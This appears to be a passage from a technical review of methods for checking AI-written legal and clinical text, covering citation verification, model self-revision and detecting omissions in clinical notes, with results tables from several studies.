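The answers Magesh and colleagues collected include one about *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision on how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud had to repay. The law reduces the sum by "any part" of the property that the victim has got back. Westlaw's tool wrote that a lender gets back part of the loan when it takes possession of the house that secured it. This answer passes the first two steps of a citation check and fails the third:

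| Step | Result for *Robers* | Can software settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the case exist? | Yes | Usually, but a case missing from the database may still be real |
| 2. Is the quotation exact? | Yes, the words "any part" are in the decision | Yes, if it has the full text |
| 3. Does the passage support the claim? | No, the court held the opposite | No, but a model can flag doubtful claims |
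| 4. Is the decision still good law? | No need to check, since the claim has already failed | Partly, by listing later decisions that criticise or overrule it |

To check that a cited case exists, software looks up the reference number and compares the name. Both have to match, because a model can attach an invented name to a real number. One citation in the ChatGPT experiment used the number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* with the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas".

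A case that the software cannot find may be real but missing from the database. Liu and colleagues tested models on excerpts from old court briefs, half of them with planted errors. The excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a direct lookup could not find in CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere before classifying a citation.

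Ordinary software can check a quotation against the judgment, allowing for marked omissions and changes. This is more reliable than asking a model, although GPT-5 found 95.2% of the planted misquotations, most of which changed only a word or two. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbering.

An exact-match check covers only text in quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

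To check that a judgment supports a claim, somebody has to read the cited passage and enough of the surrounding text to know whether the court was stating its decision, describing one side's argument or summarising a rule it then rejected. GPT-5 found 83.2% of the planted errors in which a real judgment did not support the claim.

A model can help a reader decide what to read first, but false alarms limit its usefulness. Across all kinds of planted error, GPT-5 found 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, run in the software Claude Code, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

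About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were wrong, far more than in most briefs. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. If 20 out of 1,000 citations were wrong, these results imply roughly the following:

| Model | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 390 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 60 |

This estimate treats each flag as one citation and assumes false alarms are as common in a real brief as in the test. Some false alarms would still be useful, because the models also found more than ten real mistakes that lawyers made before language models were in use.

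**Good law.** A citator is a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. Westlaw and LexisNexis sell access to theirs. According to Liu and colleagues, CourtListener doesn't have this information, so people without a subscription may be unable to check whether a decision is still good law. Many of them have no lawyer, and Hicks reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves.

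Even a citator may not show whether a decision is still good law on the point a lawyer needs. Westlaw's red flag means that the decision is no longer good law on at least one point, which may be a different one. A decision with no warning can also mislead. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

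Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no citation to check and saw no warning that the case had been overruled. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases with red warning flags after the model had written the text.

Finally, a decision can be good law and still not bind the court that will hear the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should also consider factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. Software can compare courts and dates, but deciding whether a ruling applies to a new set of facts requires legal judgement.

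A brief can pass all four steps and still omit the most important case, because the check starts from citations already in the text. To find a missing authority, a lawyer has to search again, preferably with a different tool or different terms, and look for decisions that favour the other side.

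## Having a model critique and revise its own text

A check on a finished draft produces a list of suspected errors, which somebody still has to correct. Self-revision gives that job to a language model, often the one that wrote the draft. The designs differ mainly in what the model has to work with when it revises. Suppose a draft note says that a man takes metformin, when it is his wife who takes it:

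| Design | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rereading | Reads its draft again, looks for mistakes and rewrites it | "Is anything in this note wrong?" |
| Separate questions | Answers questions about the draft's claims without seeing the draft, then rewrites it | "Which drugs does the patient take?" |
| Outside evidence | Revises with something it lacked before, such as a retrieved document, a detector's report or an example of a similar mistake | "The transcript mentions metformin only in a sentence about his wife" |

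### Rereading without new information

Several early papers reported that models got better answers by criticising their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The software had used the key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right, so revision could never spoil a correct answer. Without the key, accuracy fell:

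| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of revision | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in the mathematics test, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Asking a model to criticize its answer suggests that the answer may contain an error, but doesn't give the model a new way to find it.

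Huang and colleagues also found that revision can appear to work because the original prompt was poor. In one earlier writing experiment, the criticism prompt had explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang's team moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. A hospital that wants a second pass to check that the note records drug allergies should first try putting that requirement in the drafting prompt.

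Later tests suggest that the 2023 conclusion is too broad. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate criticism stage improved results in most of the settings tested, and that further rounds continued to correct wrong answers and rarely changed right answers to wrong ones.

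But revising its own work can still make a model less accurate. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revision because errors in its earlier attempts influenced the next one. Its accuracy rose when it solved each problem several times from scratch and software picked the most common answer.

A better model may also gain less from revising its own work. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, which are easy to spot on a second look. DeepSeek more often set the problem up wrongly.

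All of these tests used questions with a definite answer. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tested revision on discharge instructions that the small model Llama-3.1-8B wrote from hospital records. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced each text counted the hallucinations:

| Method | All hallucinations | Unsupported conditions | Unsupported medications | Contradicted facts |
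|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 29 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Plain rereading | 31 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT | 25 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Revision guided by MedAlign categories | 22 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

MedCAT is software that recognises medical terms and links them to standard vocabularies. The other detector was a language model with a list of error categories from an earlier project, MedAlign.

When the model simply reread and revised its text, it removed most of the contradictions but added drugs and conditions that the record did not support. The clinicians also rated the revised texts as more relevant than the first drafts (4.20 against 3.23 out of 5), so the model may have added useful content but made some of it up.

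The counts are so small that a split as uneven as 29 against 22 would occur about 40% of the time even if the two methods were equally prone to error. *VeriSim* (2026) gives stronger support for outside evidence, although from a different task. It had language models play patients in 2,100 conversations and measured how often they hallucinated. The rate was 24.2% without a check, 17.8% when a prompt told a model to verify the replies, and 6.7% when the verifier could also look up a medical vocabulary.

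### Answering questions without seeing the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to improve on plain rereading. In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers the questions, and rewrites the draft to agree with the answers. In the best versions, the model answers without seeing the draft, because a model that can see a false claim tends to repeat it.

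The researchers tested several versions on biographies written by Llama 65B. An automatic checker looked up each fact. The last two columns are estimates from the averages:

| Version | Facts per biography | Share supported | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Questions answered separately | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
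| Answered separately, then compared with the draft | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last version more than halved the number of false facts and lost about one true fact for every two biographies. Making the comparison a separate step seems to have helped the model keep the true facts.

More correct content was lost when the model had to list people by profession and birthplace. The version that did best on this task removed 77% of the false names but also 36% of the true ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of true names relatively small, and in absolute terms it was only about one name for every five lists. But losing a third of the correct entries from a medication list would be dangerous.

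Later papers also support hiding the draft from the model during checking. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has the model answer the verification questions separately when it tests Chain-of-Verification as a rival method, because a model that sees its earlier solution may defend it. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, argues that checking a proposed answer can amount to answering the question again, but with a plausible answer influencing the model.

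The original method also has a limitation in specialised work: the model answered the checking questions from memory, so it could confirm a false claim it had learned in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore combines the method with document search.

For a clinical note, the model can answer each question from the transcript, with the draft hidden. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact stated in a yes-or-no question, whether it was right or wrong. "What allergies does the patient report?" is therefore a better check than "Is the patient allergic to aspirin?"

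### Med-HEAL: revising with an example of a similar mistake

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, combined self-criticism with retrieved examples. Their system answers questions about patients from discharge summaries in four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it finds one, software retrieves an example from a library of earlier answers. The model then writes a new answer, guided by the example and its own description of the error.
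4. The model checks the new answer for errors. If the correction has made things worse, the system keeps the original.

To build the library, the researchers had BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answer 962 questions from EHRNoteQA, which is based on real hospital records. GPT-4o compared the answers with clinician-approved reference answers and marked 348 as wrong. In one of these, BioMistral wrote that a patient had broken a thigh bone in a fall and that surgeons had fixed it with a nail. According to the record, a drug had caused the fracture and the patient had a hip replacement.

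The researchers call all 348 wrong answers hallucinations, but many involved missing information. GPT-4o detected incomplete reasoning in 82.2% of the 348 and fabricated sources in only 5.2%.

According to the paper, the system uses the detected error to find a contrasting example, but its retrieval formula compares only the discharge summaries. A model that had left out a drug might therefore be given an example about a wrong date because the two patients had similar illnesses. The paper's description of the prompt also mentions a correct example rather than a contrasting pair, so it is unclear exactly what the model was given.

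Liao and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on the same 962 questions, using one fifth of the collection at a time as the library and the rest as the test. GPT-4o again judged the answers. The paper gives two sets of results, one straight from GPT-4o and one adjusted for GPT-4o's own mistakes. Converted to error rates, they are:

| Model | GPT-4o's count, before | GPT-4o's count, after | Adjusted, before | Adjusted, after |
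|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 46.2% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 23.1% | 18.1% | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 9.9% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

In the adjusted figures, which are the paper's main result, all five models improved, and the change was statistically significant for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5. But by GPT-4o's count, BioMistral got worse.

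The adjustment formula can't explain the disagreement. Applied to GPT-4o's counts, it reproduces all five adjusted "before" figures but none of the "after" figures. It gives error rates after revision of 16.9% for DeepSeek and 55.8% for BioMistral. The paper describes the adjusted results as the best that Med-HEAL achieved, so they may come from a different run or a more favourable version of the system. The adjustment is also uncertain because it relies on medical students' checks of 100 answers, only 13 of which were wrong.

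DeepSeek improved clearly in both sets, while Llama and Qwen3 gained one or two percentage points. BioMistral may have been unable to do the task at all. It could read only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a long discharge summary left little room for the criticism and the example. Also, when asked for criticism, it often gave unrelated medical facts.

The paper does not test the criticism, the example and the final comparison separately, but it does show that examples alone were not enough. Without self-criticism, giving DeepSeek a correct example, a mistake with its correction, or both raised its error rate from 23.1% to between 24.1% and 25.3%. The other models improved by less than one percentage point or got worse. Criticism may therefore be the useful part, or the example may help only once the model has identified an error.

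The paper also does not report how often the final comparison rejected a new answer. This safeguard is limited because the model that made the mistake also judges whether the correction is better. It can catch a plainly worse revision, but probably not an error the model cannot recognise.

The whole process took about two to four times as long as a single answer. Telling Qwen3 to state its answer and then explain its reasoning was quicker and worked slightly better, lowering its error rate to 5.7% by GPT-4o's count, compared with 6.6% for Med-HEAL.

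Med-HEAL also scores each answer as either right or wrong. A clinical note contains dozens of statements, and a revision can fix one while making another worse.

### Counting what revision removes and what it damages

Suppose a draft has 100 statements, of which 10 are false. The source contains 120 relevant facts, and each of the 90 true statements covers a different one. A revision pass deletes 6 false statements and 5 true ones. The last row shows what happens if the pass deletes the same 6 false statements but, instead of deleting the 5 true ones, rewrites them so that they become false:

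| Version | True | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 90 | 10 | 90/100 = 90% | 90/120 = 75% |
| 6 false and 5 true statements deleted | 85 | 4 | 85/89 = 95.5% | 85/120 = 70.8% |
| 6 false deleted, 5 true made false | 85 | 9 | 85/94 = 90.4% | 85/120 = 70.8% |

Deleting the 11 statements raises precision by 5.5 percentage points and lowers recall by 4.2. Whether that is an improvement depends on the content of the statements. Removing six wrong dates would not make up for losing the mention of one penicillin allergy. If the revision pass makes the true statements false instead of deleting them, recall falls just as far and precision hardly improves.

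Precision alone is a poor test of revision, because deletion raises it whenever the model removes a larger share of the false statements than of the true ones. Suppose a draft has 90 true statements, 10 false ones and 75% recall. Deleting 6 false statements and 20 true ones would raise precision from 90% to 94.6% (70/74) but lower recall to 58.3%.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured both kinds of change. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages retrieved from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran each question 12 times, using four ways of retrieving passages.

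They examined all 606 rejections from the first round, and a doctor confirmed which claims were false. Only 284 (47%) were false. In another 235 cases, the guidelines supported the claim and the checker was wrong to reject it. The rest mostly reflected other sources or different versions of the guidelines.

Many rejections concerned the same claim in different runs. After grouping these, the researchers traced what happened to each distinct claim:

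| Outcome | 59 false claims | 75 correct claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the checker accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Revision fixed 38 false claims and turned 15 correct ones into errors. It did more good than harm, but one new error for every two or three corrections is a high rate. The rewriting model was stronger than the checker, but it had instructions to change whatever the checker rejected. When GPT-5.4 later checked the claims itself, it did not reject 45.5% of those that rewriting had damaged.

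Masimov and colleagues say the process cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, from 284 false claims to 32 final answers with a genuine error. This compares a number of claims with a number of answers, and the count of 32 covers only answers with errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end. The final answers contained 49 such errors, 17 of which revision had introduced.

The checker also accepted false claims, which nobody then corrected. In two answers, for example, GPT-5.4 gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, based on a sample that the doctor reviewed without seeing the models' verdicts. Including these 452, the number of false claims fell from about 740 to about 500, or by roughly a third. The estimate's 95% confidence interval implies a fall of between about a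 fifth and three fifths.

Running the process several times found more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known false claims, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run costs less than two cents, but more runs also produce more wrong rejections.

A developer can measure the damage more directly by giving the reviser text that needs no correction. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of Chinese professional writing, counts the edits models make to error-free passages. A system that had to list its planned edits before making them changed less of this text than systems that found and rewrote errors in one pass. *FactCorrector* (2026) also tests whether correction leaves true answers unchanged. On answers with errors, its method raised precision by an average of 21 percentage points, but a rival method, CRITIC, lowered precision for one of the four models.

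### Damage from repeated editing

If one pass helps, a second may seem worthwhile. But suppose each pass in the worked example removes 60% of the remaining false statements and 5.6% of the remaining true ones, the same shares as the first:

| Pass | False statements removed | True statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 |
| Second | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Third | 1.0 | 4.5 |

From the second pass on, the reviser deletes more true statements than false ones. Real results could be worse, because the errors that remain after the first pass are likely to be the hardest for the model to find.

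Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up over a series of ordinary edits. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and computer code. Each edit had an opposite that should restore the original. For example, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged the files again. Software compared the restored document with the original, with 100 meaning a perfect match:

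| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These were the three best models. About 80% of the loss in score came from occasional edits that each lowered it by at least 10 points, rather than from a steady accumulation of small mistakes. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones more often kept it but changed it, which is harder for a reader to notice.

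These figures do not predict how much a clinical note would lose. The researchers chose edits that reorganised whole documents, whereas a reviser usually changes a few sentences. Short documents also lost much less. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a typical note, and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, since OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. Still, a good result after one or two edits is weak evidence that a long series of edits is safe.

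Some systems already revise clinical text in a loop. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NHS England created records for 70 fictional patients, with 20 to 50 notes each, so that developers can test software without real records. GPT-4o first writes a timeline of the patient's stay, then a note for each event. A validator, which is another call to a language model, compares the note with the timeline and the patient's details and rewrites it if necessary. Further validators can then check and rewrite the result in turn.

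Each validator sees the timeline as well as the latest note, so it can restore a fact that an earlier validator removed. Its instructions say that it must ensure the note includes every important detail of the event, but may accept added details that are realistic and consistent with the event. That suits fictional patients, whose notes need more detail than the timeline provides. In a real patient's note, accepting such details would allow plausible hallucinations to build up from one round to the next.

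Clinicians reviewed the notes and LLM judges scored them, but the paper does not compare notes before and after validation. It therefore provides no evidence that the loop made the notes more faithful, or that a second validator improved on the first.

Other systems limit how much a reviser can change. *AgenticSum* rewrites only the sentences its detector flags, and a supervising component decides when to stop. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes, checks each finding against the full note and sends back only those that fail. The component that standardizes the findings' format doesn't receive the note and can't change a finding's label, which limits its ability to introduce new evidence.

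Ordinary software can enforce a similar limit by comparing the two versions and restoring any sentence that the model changed but the checker had not flagged. This would protect true statements that the checker accepted, but not those it wrongly flagged, and it would not recover facts that the first draft left out.

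## Checking a note against a list of facts to find omissions

A model revising a note can restore a missing fact only if a check first finds the omission. The usual check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the Composo team that audited three commercial scribes, found that such judges are good at noticing false statements but do little better than chance at noticing omissions. They do better when they list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note.

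### Errors in public reference notes

To test a judge on omissions, researchers need notes in which they know exactly what is missing. Public collections such as PriMock57 and ACI-Bench include a clinician's note for each consultation, and many studies treat that note as the right answer. The team had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or treats the patient:

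| Material discrepancy | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Wrong fact | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one consultation, for example, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

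The 100% figure is less informative than the counts, because a single model applied a strict standard. PriMock57's notes are also short by design, which inflates the number of missing facts. Excluding missing facts, the reference notes still averaged 4.8 material discrepancies in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench. A scribe that got those details right would lose marks for disagreeing with the reference note.

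### Building pairs with one known error

The team therefore built its own test notes, using the two public collections and some consultations it had written itself:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. On the consultations the team had written, this step recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the authors had listed by hand.
2. A model corrected the reference note against the transcript and the list, which produced a clean note.
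3. Software or a model made a flawed twin of the clean note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.
4. Models from two different companies checked the newly made omissions, and the team discarded any pair that failed.

Removing a fact was harder than expected, because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed the check, often because part of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

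Of the 500 pairs in the finished collection, 298 have an omission and 202 have added or altered content. The main tests used 495 of the pairs, with 293 omissions and 112 different clean notes.

### How eight judges scored

The team tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The designs covered every combination of three choices: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing facts, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged once or eight times.

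For each design, the researchers compared the judge's results for the two notes in each pair:

*paired score = (pairs in which the flawed note did worse + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs*

A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. These are four of them:

| What the judge looked for | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
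|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Unsupported statements | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Unsupported statements and missing facts | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Unsupported statements and missing facts | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Half of the designs included no question about omissions, so their low scores are expected. The other four included one but still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

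In a hospital, a judge has to decide whether to flag a note without a clean version of the same note to compare it with. The yes-or-no judge that looked for missing facts and answered eight times flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions and 32.1% of the clean ones. The corresponding judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Doctors may not have this weakness. In a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. The comparison is rough because the task was different.

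### Why omissions are hard to detect

The judge can check a false statement in a note against the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters even in a very simple task. They gave 14 models a poem, a list of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. An ordinary program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

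The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of missing lines found with the share of answers that were right. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for finding a single omission in a long note. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

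Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input as it processes each word. A missing line isn't in the input, so the model can't draw on it. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the other two models tested improved by more. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. Markers aren't a practical remedy for clinical notes, because nobody can place them without already knowing where the gaps are.

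*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Small models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They proposed about one addition per list even when nothing was missing, so the gap wasn't due to reluctance to suggest additions. When two items were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time. GPT-5.1's detection rate for omissions was no better than its false-alarm rate, though it seemed more balanced between the two kinds of error.

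### Five remedies that did not solve the problem

The Composo team tried five ways to improve an ordinary judge:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask about missing facts as well as unsupported statements | More flags on notes with omissions, but also on clean notes |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | Fewer flags on both |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Paired score on omissions rose by an average of only 0.036 |
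| Reword the prompt | Some improvement, but still too many false alarms |
| Have software optimise the prompt | Improvement disappeared on new consultations |

The rewording experiment used a judge from Composo's own product, whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of omissions the judge detected from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three versions, so the new instruction was an improvement. The paper still counts that version as a failure because it treats any false-alarm rate above 10% as unusable.

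The team optimised prompts with GEPA, the automatic method that produced the cautious prompts in *Cancer-Myth*. In one case, the new prompt's paired score was 5.2 percentage points higher than the original's on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 others. A hospital that tunes a prompt on a few dozen notes could easily be misled in the same way.

To keep costs down, the judge in all five experiments ran with its reasoning turned off and could write no more than 1,024 tokens. One prompt that GEPA produced told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, but the judge could not do so within these limits.

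### Asking about one fact at a time

The team built a pipeline that separates this procedure into several model calls:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and takes a second look at those it first judged absent.
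4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

"Does this note contain the patient's clindamycin allergy?" is a much easier question for a model than "Is anything missing?" because the first specifies what to look for. The jury in the MedAgentBrief study showed that models can answer such specific questions well.

Unlike the fact list in the Tortus experiment, this one is used only to check a finished note, so a mistake in it can cause a false alarm or a missed omission but can't put an error into the record.

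The rule about critical facts in the last step matters as much as the list. In a test on 47 consultations, it detected 20.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging notes that contained a low share of the listed facts detected only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers from the model. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

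The second method uses the prompt from GEPA, now with reasoning turned on. In a single call, the judge lists the facts, checks them and gives the note a score out of 10. In the main test, software flagged a note if it scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

On the full set of pairs, the pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. The single-call method detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, of which 200 have an omission:

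| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, asked eight times | 85 | 257 | 115 |
| Composo's product judge, reworded | 51 | 97 | 149 |
| Pipeline | 49 | 22 | 151 |
| Single call | 74 | 50 | 126 |

About 69% of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 60% of the single call's. The single call would find 25 more omissions but would also raise 28 more false alarms. Both would miss most omissions, although they do better on critical ones, of which the pipeline detects 39.7% and the single call 58.9%.

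The false alarm estimates are uncertain because they come from only 112 clean notes. The pipeline flagged three of them, and the single call flagged seven. The 95% confidence intervals are 7 to 61 false alarms per 800 clean notes for the pipeline and 25 to 98 for the single call.

The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note and the single call $0.046. The lower price appears to cover one run, so a vote over three would cost about $0.14. The pipeline's flag is more useful because it names the missing fact and quotes the transcript. A clinician can check in seconds whether a note mentions a clindamycin allergy, but would have to reread the whole note to interpret a score of 8 out of 10.

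The pipeline is poor at finding hallucinations, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note. Its paired score on added or altered content was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single call. A clinic using the pipeline would need a separate check for hallucinations.

### How much of the gain came from the list

The team also changed one part at a time. These are the paired scores on omissions in the 47 consultations:

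| What the judge had | Paired score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no reasoning | 0.570 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.634 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| The same, with both | 0.699 |
| A separate answer for each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

The list alone produced about a third of the gain, and requiring a separate answer for each fact produced the rest. Reasoning also helped, but less. The last row comes from a simpler version of the pipeline that doesn't grade the facts.

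The single-call method's instruction to list the facts may matter less than the reasoning. With reasoning on, the method scored 0.669, almost exactly the same as the ordinary prompt with reasoning. The method stands out because it gave nearly all the clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, which made it easy to choose a threshold. The team did not test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same.

Another concern is that the pipeline resembles the procedure that built the test. Both start by extracting facts from the transcript, and they share some models. Composo, whose researchers designed the pipeline, also sells evaluation tools. However, a simple checking method that used different prompts and had the judge model extract its own list of facts got almost the same paired score on omissions (0.80). The team also published the pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers, and reported that the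 judge from its own product did badly.

In a blind review of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician on the team agreed with the pipeline every time. But no clinician outside the team has confirmed that a good note needs the removed facts.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the team removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement of it elsewhere. For example, an allergy might be missing from the allergy section but still appear in the plan. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes. The single call flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

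It is debatable whether these are omissions. The panel in the scribe audit did not count such cases, and a careful reader can still find a fact that remains in the note. Excluding these 57 notes raises the pipeline's detection rate from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single call's from 36.9% to 44.1%.

A statement's location can still matter. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing would miss it, as would software that reads only that section. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

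### Real notes and a different model

The team also ran both methods on 261 notes from Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes. In 87 of them, the audit had verified an omission. In the other 174, it had found no errors of any kind:

| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |

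Both methods detected more omissions than before, but they also flagged far more of the other notes. Real notes leave out more than the test notes did. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note and 1.1 from each test note. Some of the apparent false alarms are therefore probably real omissions that the audit's strict panel did not accept.

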